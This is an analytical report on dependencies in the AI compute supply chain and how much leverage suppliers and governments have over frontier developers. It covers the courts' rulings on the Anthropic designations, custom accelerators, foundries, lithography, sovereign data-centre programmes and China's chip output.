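| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | They could not use Claude in work on defence contracts | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September); rehearing requested |

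### How the suppliers responded

No major cloud or chip supplier is publicly known to have stopped serving Anthropic. In early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon said Claude would remain available to their customers outside defence work. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Hegseth's post, Trump's directive and the section 3252 designation. Anthropic's large new compute contracts with Google and Amazon began in April and May. In May, SpaceX, a major military contractor, agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

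Companies that bought Claude were more nervous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and that many were looking for a way to stop using it. Over a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

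Trade associations for government contractors told the court that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Four technology groups, including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, also supported Anthropic in its other case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A contractor can replace Claude fairly cheaply, whereas Amazon and Google would have lost a huge customer in Anthropic and damaged their investments in it. This may explain why contractors responded more strongly, although they were also the main targets of the formal designations. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but its annualised revenue more than tripled in the quarter when the dispute broke out.

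### What the courts left the government able to do

Judge Lin called Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the target. She ruled that it exceeded his authority. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand.

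The government still has informal power over suppliers after her ruling. She noted that the department could enforce such a ban by quietly refusing future contracts to companies that ignored it. This would be harder to challenge in court than a published order, because a cloud provider that loses a military contract may never be able to prove why.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The law defines supply chain risk to include the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that this covered the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, even if the company's motives were good. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because that case concerned a law with a narrower definition.

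On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The majority's reading could also discourage suppliers from keeping the power to correct anyone. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that a software company might count as a risk simply because it can push updates or cut off a customer that doesn't pay. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider might count as a risk if it reserved the right to suspend an unsafe model used by the Pentagon. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the government could now penalise any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked.

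Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the government's position and argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. It is reasonable to worry about a company's power over soldiers in the field, though Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

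Whether government pressure corrects a developer depends as much on what the government demands as on how strong the pressure is. Hegseth tried to make a developer remove restrictions that the developer considered necessary for safety. A government that could order suppliers to cut off a reckless developer could also use that power to punish a cautious one.

### Why power abroad does not carry over to developers at home

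Export law lets the United States stop Nvidia from sending a chip to Shanghai, but a sale to a data centre in Texas is not an export. The foreign-product rule also doesn't give officials a general power to stop TSMC from supplying an American developer because its models look dangerous. The government has agencies, licences and years of practice for denying compute to foreign rivals, but nothing comparable for denying it to a domestic company.

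The Defense Production Act might fill part of the gap. It allows the president to prioritise some orders and allocate scarce materials for national defence. A president could perhaps argue that chips should go to other users while a developer repaired a dangerous system. The developer would probably sue, and the Anthropic cases suggest that courts would examine the legal basis closely. Congress could provide a clearer legal basis by requiring a licence for the largest training runs.

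With such a law, however, the government could order the developer itself to stop. It would need suppliers mainly if the developer disobeyed or hid what it was doing, and in that case only cloud providers could cut off compute quickly. Export controls would help prevent an American developer from moving its training abroad to avoid the law, because the government could refuse to license the export of the advanced chips it wanted to send there.

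## Do in-house chips end the dependence?

A supplier or a government can withhold chips only from a developer that has to get them from someone else. Google DeepMind has long had in-house chips, Meta and OpenAI have designed their own, and Anthropic is hiring a chip team. SpaceXAI has no comparable project, although Tesla, another of Elon Musk's companies, designs AI chips. If every developer designed its own accelerator, Nvidia would lose most of its power to cut them off, but the developers would still need someone to manufacture the chips.

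### What it takes to design an accelerator

A company may have to spend about $500 million to design one advanced AI chip, industry sources estimate in a report carried by NDTV (2026). The work goes roughly like this:

1. Architects decide how much arithmetic, memory and networking the chip needs for the models it will run.
2. Engineers describe the circuits in code and simulate them to find mistakes, using software from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys.
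3. They add ready-made circuit blocks under licence, such as the ones that move data between chips.
4. A physical design team turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors that the foundry can manufacture.
5. The team sends the layout to the foundry, which is called tape-out. Samples come back months later, and a serious mistake can mean another round.
6. The foundry makes the chips in volume, a packaging line joins them to their memory, and other companies build the boards and racks.

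A company that owns a chip's design may do only part of the work of producing the chip. OpenAI did the core design of its first chip, Jalapeño, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, and the electronics company Celestica worked on boards and racks.

OpenAI (2026) says that Jalapeño took only nine months from initial design to tape-out, partly because its own AI models helped. That figure probably leaves out a lot of preparation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips* reports that the two companies had been working together for over 18 months by October 2025. 聯合新聞網's *AWS re:Invent 登場 Trainium4與3SR雙晶片+代理式資安受矚目* (2026) reports a similar claim from Amazon, that AI agents designed some important circuits for its next chip in about a week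 instead of months. If AI keeps making design faster and cheaper, more companies will be able to design accelerators, but they will all rely on the same few factories to make them.

### How far each project has got

| Chip | Built for | Status in early December 2026 | Outside design partner | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Training and running models | In volume; Google also sells it | Broadcom; reportedly MediaTek for some versions | TSMC |
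| Amazon Trainium | Training and running models | In volume; sales to outsiders planned for 2027 | Reportedly Marvell and Alchip | TSMC |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Running models | In use since January, in much smaller numbers | Not officially named | TSMC |
| Meta MTIA | Mainly recommendations and running models | In use, in smaller numbers than TPUs | Broadcom | TSMC |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Running models | First deployment planned by the end of 2026 | Broadcom | Reportedly TSMC |
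| Anthropic's chip | Reportedly running models | Early development | Not announced | Reportedly Samsung |

Google used to keep its TPUs and rent out time on them. In 2026 it began selling some for use in other companies' data centres, though it still keeps most of them (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, July 2026). Oracle announced in October that it would offer TPUs in its cloud. For 2027, TD Cowen expects TPU sales of $62.5 billion, while Wells Fargo expects $99 billion (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Google*, 2026).

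Google's sales of TPUs make the company less useful as a point of correction. Google can switch off a TPU that it rents out, but once it has sold the chip, it can only refuse to sell more or stop updating the software.

Amazon is moving the same way. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive has said the company will sell Trainium3 chips to outsiders in 2027. The next version, Trainium4, is due in the second half of that year. *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* (Head Topics) reports that Amazon plans to connect Trainium4 chips to each other partly with Nvidia's NVLink Fusion. So a company that replaces Nvidia's processor may still buy another part from Nvidia, though Amazon will also use UALink, a rival standard.

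Microsoft and Meta have working chips of their own but depend on them much less. Microsoft uses Maia 200 to run models, including OpenAI's. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, mainly to choose which posts and ads people see. It intends the newer versions mostly for running generative models.

OpenAI has the most ambitious plans. It wants 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators by the end of 2029 (OpenAI 2025), about five times the computing capacity it had from all suppliers at the end of 2025. In June 2026 it had only engineering samples running in a laboratory. In December it was reportedly discussing a first site of about 300 megawatts, or 3 per cent of the target, with the SoftBank-backed company SB Energy (CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*).

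OpenAI will also still need other companies to house its chips. It would lease the SB Energy site, and Microsoft will probably buy 40 per cent of the Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeno, a custom chip built for LLM inference*. Microsoft could switch those off just as it could switch off Nvidia chips in the same building.

Anthropic is years behind. In August it confirmed that it was building a team to design chips together with its Claude models, so that the hardware has exactly as much memory as the models need. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic could partner with Samsung to build its first custom AI chip* (2026) described early talks with Samsung in July, with no contract or finished design. Less than two weeks later, Zafar's *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed report that Samsung had won the order.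 iTiger, an investors' news feed, has since mentioned talks with TSMC too, so the choice of foundry seems far from settled.

### Can a chip that only runs models protect a training run?

Jalapeño and Anthropic's planned chip are for inference, so a developer would still need other chips for large training runs. But it can move its customers onto the inference chips and use all its other chips for training. Nvidia therefore might not be able to stop OpenAI's training if OpenAI had plenty of Jalapeños.

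Serving paying customers and free users took at most 34 per cent of Anthropic's compute budget in the first half of 2026. If inference chips took over all of that work, Anthropic could raise the compute for its other work by up to about half (from 66 to 100 per cent of the present budget) without buying new training chips. Inference chips may also help with reinforcement learning directly, since much of that work consists of running the model.

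### Has Nvidia's share fallen?

Nvidia accounted for about 65 per cent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Financial analysts often give higher figures, such as Mizuho Securities' 70 to 95 per cent in 2024. These usually leave out in-house chips, so the difference doesn't show that Nvidia's share has fallen.

A rough estimate suggests that Nvidia's share of compute changed little in 2025. The world's stock of compute tripled that year, so it must have been about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. By then Nvidia had shipped most of its 4 million Hopper chips, and older chips and the first Blackwells might add another million H100-equivalents. That gives Nvidia 4 to 5 million, or 60 to 75 per cent of that stock. In-house chips and Nvidia's sales were both growing very fast.

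The share could fall faster from now on. Suppose the stock triples again in a year and Nvidia makes only half of the new compute. Its share of the total would drop from 65 to 55 per cent, because (65 + 2 × 50) ÷ 3 is 55. After another year like that it would be about 52 per cent. But even the Wells Fargo estimate for TPU sales in 2027 is only about half of the $194 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in the year to January 2026, and Nvidia has kept growing. (TPU sales leave out the many TPUs that Google keeps, so this comparison understates Google's total production.)

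Tom's Hardware notes that TPUs are now the largest item in Anthropic's contracts. In the October filing, the deals with Broadcom and Google came to about $276 billion, those for Nvidia chips from four providers to $251 billion, and those with Amazon to at least $110 billion. If the further TPUs that Anthropic expects to take between 2028 and 2031 are included, Nvidia chips made up 31 to 32 per cent of the named deals. Of the five developers, only Google DeepMind clearly depends less on Nvidia.

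### Where the number of correction points rises

In addition to its orders from Nvidia and Broadcom, OpenAI has agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and inference chips from Cerebras. Meta also has a 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD. The table shows how many designers would have to refuse if these chips and the in-house chips were all delivered in large numbers.

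| Developer | Designers that would have to refuse in late 2026 | If the announced chips arrive | Which designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 5 | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras, Broadcom |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4, or 5 with its own chip | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom, perhaps a new partner |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | Nvidia, Broadcom |
| Meta | 1 | 3 | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom |
| SpaceXAI | 1 | 1 | Nvidia |
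| All five | 3 | 5 or 6 | All of the above |

As before, the late-2026 column counts only the designers whose refusal would stop most of a developer's new chips. Nvidia can stop most of OpenAI's new chips today, but in a few years it may be one of five designers that would have to refuse. For chips that can train large models, which leaves out Jalapeño and Cerebras, OpenAI would depend on three designers.

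OpenAI may soon have another source of chips. An unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) said OpenAI intends to buy TPUs. That would not change the count in the table if Broadcom can stop both TPUs and Jalapeños.

In-house chips hardly change the number of suppliers further up the chain. Nearly all of these chips need high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make no matter who designs the chip. All three also invested in Anthropic in May 2026, which may give them another reason not to refuse it.

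Amazon's new Trainium3SR system avoids high-bandwidth memory for one task, generating answers. It includes a chip that stores the model in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor itself, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*. Ordinary Trainium3 chips with high-bandwidth memory still process the user's prompt first. SRAM also takes up much more room on the silicon, so a developer that used it to depend less on memory makers would need more wafers from its foundry.

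In-house chips and Nvidia's chips also share packaging capacity. The newsletter Memorandum calls packaging a bottleneck because most advanced AI chips have to pass through a few production lines. If those lines are full, a new in-house chip takes the place of an Nvidia chip and adds nothing to the world's total supply.

### Broadcom's position

Broadcom helps several developers design chips that compete with each other. Its six core customers include Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (Hsiao, 2026, *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative*). For Anthropic, the chips are TPUs, which Broadcom leases to it with the help of a large loan. Broadcom contributes circuits for fast communication between chips, experience with physical design, and an established relationship with TSMC.

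This makes Broadcom a correction point for four of the five developers. As OpenAI and Meta replace Nvidia chips with their own, part of their dependence moves from Nvidia to Broadcom. If Nvidia and Broadcom both refused to supply them, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI would lose nearly all their new chips, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic would have to rely on AMD, Amazon or Cerebras.

However, Broadcom is easier to replace than TSMC. Amazon has designed its chips without Broadcom, and Marvell, Alchip and MediaTek offer similar services. Google has reportedly already given MediaTek part of its TPU work. If MediaTek could take over the rest, the counts in the table would rise by one for every developer that relies on TPUs. Switching partners in the middle of a design would still delay a developer, perhaps by a year or more, because the new partner would have to replace Broadcom's circuit blocks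 and redo much of the layout.

Broadcom also knows less than a cloud provider about how developers use its chips. It learns what a chip can do, how many the customer wants, and when. It might notice that a developer is preparing for an enormous increase in compute, but it would not see a dangerous training run.

### Could another foundry replace TSMC?

Three existing companies and one proposed venture might eventually make leading accelerators at scale.

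| Foundry | AI customers | Dates and volume |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Tesla; Nvidia for its Groq 3 inference chip; Anthropic, unconfirmed | Tesla contract worth $16.5 billion, running to the end of 2033 |
| Intel | Microsoft, for a chip it has not described | 18A process in volume production since late 2025, at first mainly for Intel's own processors |
| Rapidus, Japan | Agreements with smaller designers such as Tenstorrent and Preferred Networks | Mass production planned for 2027 |
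| Terafab, United States | Tesla and SpaceX | Musk announced it in March 2026; Intel later joined |

Samsung is the furthest ahead. It will make Tesla's AI6 chip in Texas, and it has signed a memorandum with Broadcom to cooperate on future AI chips, according to Asia Today's *앤트로픽도 AI칩 자체 개발…삼성 파운드리, ASIC 시장 확대 기회 잡나*. But the Tesla contract averages about $2 billion a year, while TSMC's revenue in 2025 was over $120 billion. Tesla also wants AI6 mainly for cars and robots.

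If Samsung made Anthropic's chip, Anthropic would have a supply of new accelerators that TSMC could not cut off. Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory and packages chips, so it could supply the processor, the memory and the packaging for the same product. In that case, Samsung could halt production on its own.

Intel has the technology but has struggled to win customers. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might abandon its next process, 14A, if no large outside customer chose it. The US government and Nvidia have since bought stakes in Intel, which makes it more likely to stay in the business. Rapidus has never produced chips in volume, and Terafab would have to build a new factory and find experienced staff, which usually takes years.

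A developer can't send its TSMC design to one of these factories unchanged. Each foundry has its own design rules and circuit libraries, so engineers would have to redo much of the physical layout and test the chip again. To use a second foundry in an emergency, a developer would need to have paid for a second version of the chip in advance.

A small second source would also leave TSMC with most of its power. Suppose Samsung won 20 per cent of accelerator production and TSMC kept 80. Stopping all new accelerators would then require both companies to refuse to make them, but TSMC could still cut off four-fifths of the supply by itself. The effective number of foundries would be only about 1.5.

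### Could anything replace ASML outside China?

A second foundry does not remove the dependence on lithography. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all use EUV machines from ASML.

Canon sells a different kind of machine, which presses a circuit pattern into a soft coating like a stamp. It delivered one to a research centre in Texas in 2024 and says the method can produce patterns as fine as those in 5-nanometre chips. But the stamp touches the wafer, so dirt and wear can cause defects, and lining up dozens of layers is difficult. The method may suit memory chips better than processors, because memory chips can tolerate more defects.

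Substrate, an American startup, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. In October 2025 it showed very fine test patterns and said it hoped to be making chips in its own factory by 2028. Printing test patterns is much easier than building a machine that can print thousands of wafers a week with very few errors, and ASML needed decades to get from one to the other. Another American company, xLight, is developing a more powerful EUV light source, but it would work with ASML's machines instead of replacing them.

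Both ASML and Nikon sell machines that use the older method, deep ultraviolet light. TSMC used this method to make Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, by printing a layer in several passes. An A100 has about 0.32 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so a developer would need around three A100s, and much more electricity, to match one H100. If ASML refused to sell EUV machines, chipmakers could still make AI chips with the older method, but compute would be far more expensive. No replacement for EUV outside China looks likely to change the number of suppliers at this stage of the supply chain before about 2030.

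### Are in-house chips mainly a way to bargain with Nvidia?

Sceptics think many in-house chips are worth more as a threat than as hardware. Nvidia's high profit margins leave it room to cut prices, so a customer that could plausibly leave can ask for a lower one. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, claimed in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia chips because it could have turned to Google's TPUs, although it hadn't yet installed any.

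Anthropic's chip project could pay for itself through lower prices for Nvidia chips, even if its own chip never reached a data centre. If a design costs half a billion dollars, Anthropic would recover the money from a 0.2 per cent discount on its $251 billion of contracts for Nvidia chips, assuming its cloud providers passed on the saving. Jon Peddie Research's *Because 138 are not enough* calls Anthropic's early exploration a "smart hedging game" and warns that custom chips still carry a high risk of failure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly explores custom chip manufacturing with Samsung*, Anthropic has played down the project, telling The Information that chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia remain central.

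Even companies with successful in-house chips keep buying Nvidia's. Amazon plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Many of its customers run software on Nvidia's CUDA platform, so the purchases may reflect their needs more than the quality of Amazon's own Trainium chips.

The sceptical view fits Anthropic's project and perhaps the early versions of Maia. It doesn't fit TPUs, which Google has used at scale for years, or Trainium, which Anthropic uses to train and run Claude. It may or may not fit OpenAI's Jalapeño. The 10-gigawatt plan is far larger than OpenAI would need just to get a discount, but making a plan costs far less than building data centres.

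The difference matters for correction because a developer can use a chip that is still mostly planned to negotiate a lower price, but can't use it to replace chips that a supplier withholds. If Nvidia stopped supplying OpenAI, OpenAI couldn't train a model on Jalapeño chips it hasn't received. Nvidia's leverage falls only as developers install other chips, and TSMC usually makes those too.

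## Do sovereign clusters and China's own chip industry end it?

Many governments are paying for AI data centres at home, often under the name "sovereign compute", so that no foreign company can cut their country off. A frontier developer whose usual providers had refused it might try to rent one of these sites. China is going much further by trying to build a complete chip supply chain that needs neither TSMC nor ASML.

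### Three tests of sovereignty

In *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask how much of a country's compute is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. Each question corresponds to a party that could correct a developer. The host government can send inspectors or cut the power, the company running the site can shut out a tenant, and the chip supplier can refuse to send more.

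The researchers surveyed nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres.

- **Location:** The nine providers had 225 cloud regions, of which 132 offered AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, and 24 of these countries had hardware suited to training. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.
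- **Operator:** American companies ran 87 of the AI regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Since only 26 were in the United States, at least 61 of the 87 must have been abroad.
- **Chips:** American companies designed over 95 per cent of the accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. Only the United States and China had any from domestic suppliers.

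The survey shows where compute exists better than how much there is, because it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000. It also leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and the data centres that companies like Meta keep for their own use. The pattern is still clear enough, with thirty-three countries passing the first test, far fewer passing the second, and almost none passing the third.

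### Who could switch off a data centre abroad?

The second test matters most for chips that a country has already installed. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which made up 48 per cent of the total value. For projects described as AI projects, their share by value was 56 per cent. The researchers could confirm a domestic operator for 11 per cent of the total value.

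A government can claim authority over its own companies even when they work abroad. Richardson and colleagues combine this principle with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, the US government could claim some authority over

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

or 76 per cent of the world total. This may be too low, because the researchers could not identify the operator for 36 per cent of the value. Where they did know the operator, American companies had about 75 per cent, and using that figure instead gives 88 per cent.

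The 54 per cent estimate may be too high. It covers only the largest type of data centre and uses spending as a crude measure of compute, and Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources. The data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the biggest state programmes began.

Even where the United States has a legal claim over an operator, it may be unable to enforce that claim. If Washington ordered an American company to cut off a tenant in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could forbid the company to comply, and Emirati police could reach the data center first. Richardson and colleagues therefore expect the United States to have to negotiate such claims with the host country. They still rank American operators as perhaps the second most far-reaching US lever over AI abroad, after export controls.

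### The main state programmes

The table applies the three tests to four programmes as they stood in late 2026.

| Programme | In operation | Announced | Operator | Chips | US export conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | First chips delivered; first 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026 | 5 gigawatts | OpenAI and Oracle for the first phase, built by the Emirati company G42 | Nvidia | No licence for approved companies |
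| Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Up to 500 megawatts with Nvidia over five years, plus other deals | Humain, owned by the state investment fund | Mainly Nvidia and AMD | Licence needed |
| EU gigafactories | None | Up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each | Public-private groups | Probably Nvidia or AMD | Generally no licence |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips by late 2025 | At least 20,000 more | Indian cloud companies | Mainly Nvidia, with some AMD and others | Generally no licence |

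The Emirati programme is the only one of the four planned on the scale of a frontier developer. At the ratio Epoch AI used for OpenAI, which had 1.74 million H100-equivalents for 1.9 gigawatts, the full 5 gigawatts would hold about 4.6 million. The first 200 megawatts would hold only about 180,000, or a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. (Newer chips do more per watt, so both figures may be low.)

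Everything after the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's present data centres. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Officials have described the opening phase as 500 megawatts, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports, but the figure in most accounts is 200.

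Iranian attacks have also led the UAE to revise its plan. Strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March 2026, and the following month Iran's armed forces named the new campus as a possible target. The government is now likely to spread the later phases over several sites, some underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This would make the compute harder to destroy, but large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

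### What the United States asked for in return

To get American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. In July 2026, during the war with Iran, the US government relaxed its export rules for the UAE. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, the UAE government and approved companies no longer need a licence for advanced chips, a status neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel has.

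The approval covers only certain companies, some of them temporarily. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists eight approved American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI but not Anthropic. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for only 270 days, until around 10 April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* cites Emirati officials as saying that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. The leading company in a sovereign compute programme may therefore change its nationality to secure its chip supply.

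This is one of the better examples of chip supply changing a buyer's behaviour. The United States made breaking with China a condition of the UAE's access. A government could in principle also attach safety conditions, such as outside evaluation of any frontier model trained at the site. But the United States used its July decision to reward military help against Iran, so safety conditions would have to compete with its other aims.

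Training models in Abu Dhabi would make OpenAI only slightly harder to correct. OpenAI already rents from Oracle and gets most of its chips from Nvidia. The new site gives G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, some power over OpenAI's compute, but it adds no new chip designer or foundry. G42 might keep the machines running if Oracle withdrew, but it would still depend on Nvidia for replacements. The ambassador openly acknowledged this, saying "We are not hedging" and "We are not diversifying away."

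### Saudi Arabia, Europe and India

Saudi Arabia's Humain plans to start with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*. Each has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so together they equal about 45,000 H100s. In November 2025, the US government authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300s to Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. That month Humain and xAI also announced a 500-megawatt data centre, which would let SpaceXAI rent from another company, though the chips would again be Nvidia's.

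Saudi Arabia has one partial exception to the usual supply chain, a data centre in Dammam that uses chips from the American startup Groq. GlobalFoundries, not TSMC, made Groq's first-generation chips, using an older process that doesn't need EUV machines, and the chips don't need high-bandwidth memory. They are for running models, so they could not replace the hardware for a large training run. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders, and Samsung is making the next version.

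The European Union has little AI compute so far, but it plans to build much more. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five AI "gigafactories", and 76 groups expressed interest in building them. If all five opened with 100,000 chips each, as fast as the GB300, they would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents in total, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Europe's best-known public machine is JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

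Some Europeans want public bodies to favour European cloud companies. *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market think tank, opposes excluding providers by nationality. It warns against withdrawing from "the only frontier-compute stack that currently exists" and recommends faster permits and more electricity instead. A European cloud company that uses Nvidia chips passes the second test but fails the third.

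Moving away from Amazon and Microsoft may even make European clouds more dependent on Nvidia. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe* describes how Nvidia could capture the market for alternatives by gathering smaller clouds on its own marketplace, DGX Lepton, and investing in new data centres that use its designs. Customers would have more cloud providers to choose from, but those providers would still depend on Nvidia's chips.

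Under India's programme, the government subsidises access to chips that private Indian companies operate, which makes them cheap and useful for local researchers. But even if all 38,000 chips were H100s, they would provide only about 2 per cent as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Japan is further along in chip design, and its Fugaku supercomputer runs on Fujitsu's own processors. Yet Fugaku's planned successor, due around 2030, will pair Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs.

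Governments may accept this dependence knowingly. CSET notes that countries can seek sovereignty in one part of the AI supply chain while relying on foreigners in another, and that those behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly. American companies now sell products to meet the demand for sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which give buyers more control over their data and where models run. Buyers will still "remain structurally dependent" on the sellers, according to the study as quoted by CIO Dive.

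None of these four programmes gives a frontier developer an independent source of new chips. They do add data-centre owners, including states that an American regulator can't easily command. This makes it harder to organise a refusal at the cloud layer, but it also means more customers depend on Nvidia and TSMC.

### China's share of the world's compute

China has to replace far more of the supply chain, because export controls keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for it and ASML from selling it EUV machines. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so a Chinese developer may have considerably more compute than the figure suggests.

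Huawei's Ascend chips have overtaken Nvidia's as the main source of computing power in China, at least on paper. Sources agree much less on how many Huawei makes. Epoch AI compared 2025 estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department. The last column of the table converts these estimates to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's speeds, about 0.34 of an H100 for the older 910B and 0.78 for the 910C.

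| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | About 560,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | About 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | About 235,000 from the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 for both together | | At most 160,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | About 200,000 | About 600,000 | About 530,000 |

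Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis's estimate most closely because it is the most detailed. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude the many Huawei chips that contained foreign parts.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei used about 500,000 dies in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2025, counting one die for each 910B and two for each 910C. The total of 1.9 million is less than the two million or more that Huawei got from TSMC through Sophgo's orders, so in principle every Ascend chip from those two years could have contained TSMC dies. The real share was lower, because SMIC, China's leading foundry, was certainly making some of the dies. Even so, Huawei's output in 2025 is poor evidence of what China could make on its own.

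Cambricon, a smaller Beijing designer, gives a cleaner measure because SMIC makes its chips. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's accounts that the company sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Each has about a quarter of an H100's peak speed, so the 2025 total came to just under 30,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 units in 2026. If it succeeded with chips of the same speed, they would come to about 130,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3 per cent of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using together at the end of 2025.

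The chip designers that Epoch AI tracks sold over 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2025, and Huawei and Cambricon together supplied about 5 per cent of them. The two companies' output would have to grow faster than everyone else's to raise China's share of world compute without imports. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of the 910C in 2026, but China would still fall further behind if the rest of the world's output tripled.

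### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC makes chips roughly comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, printing the finest layers in several passes. The extra passes take time and make defects more likely. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 per cent of the 910C dies worked, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. By the end of that year, TechInsights had found a Huawei phone chip made with a denser SMIC process that still fell short of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation.

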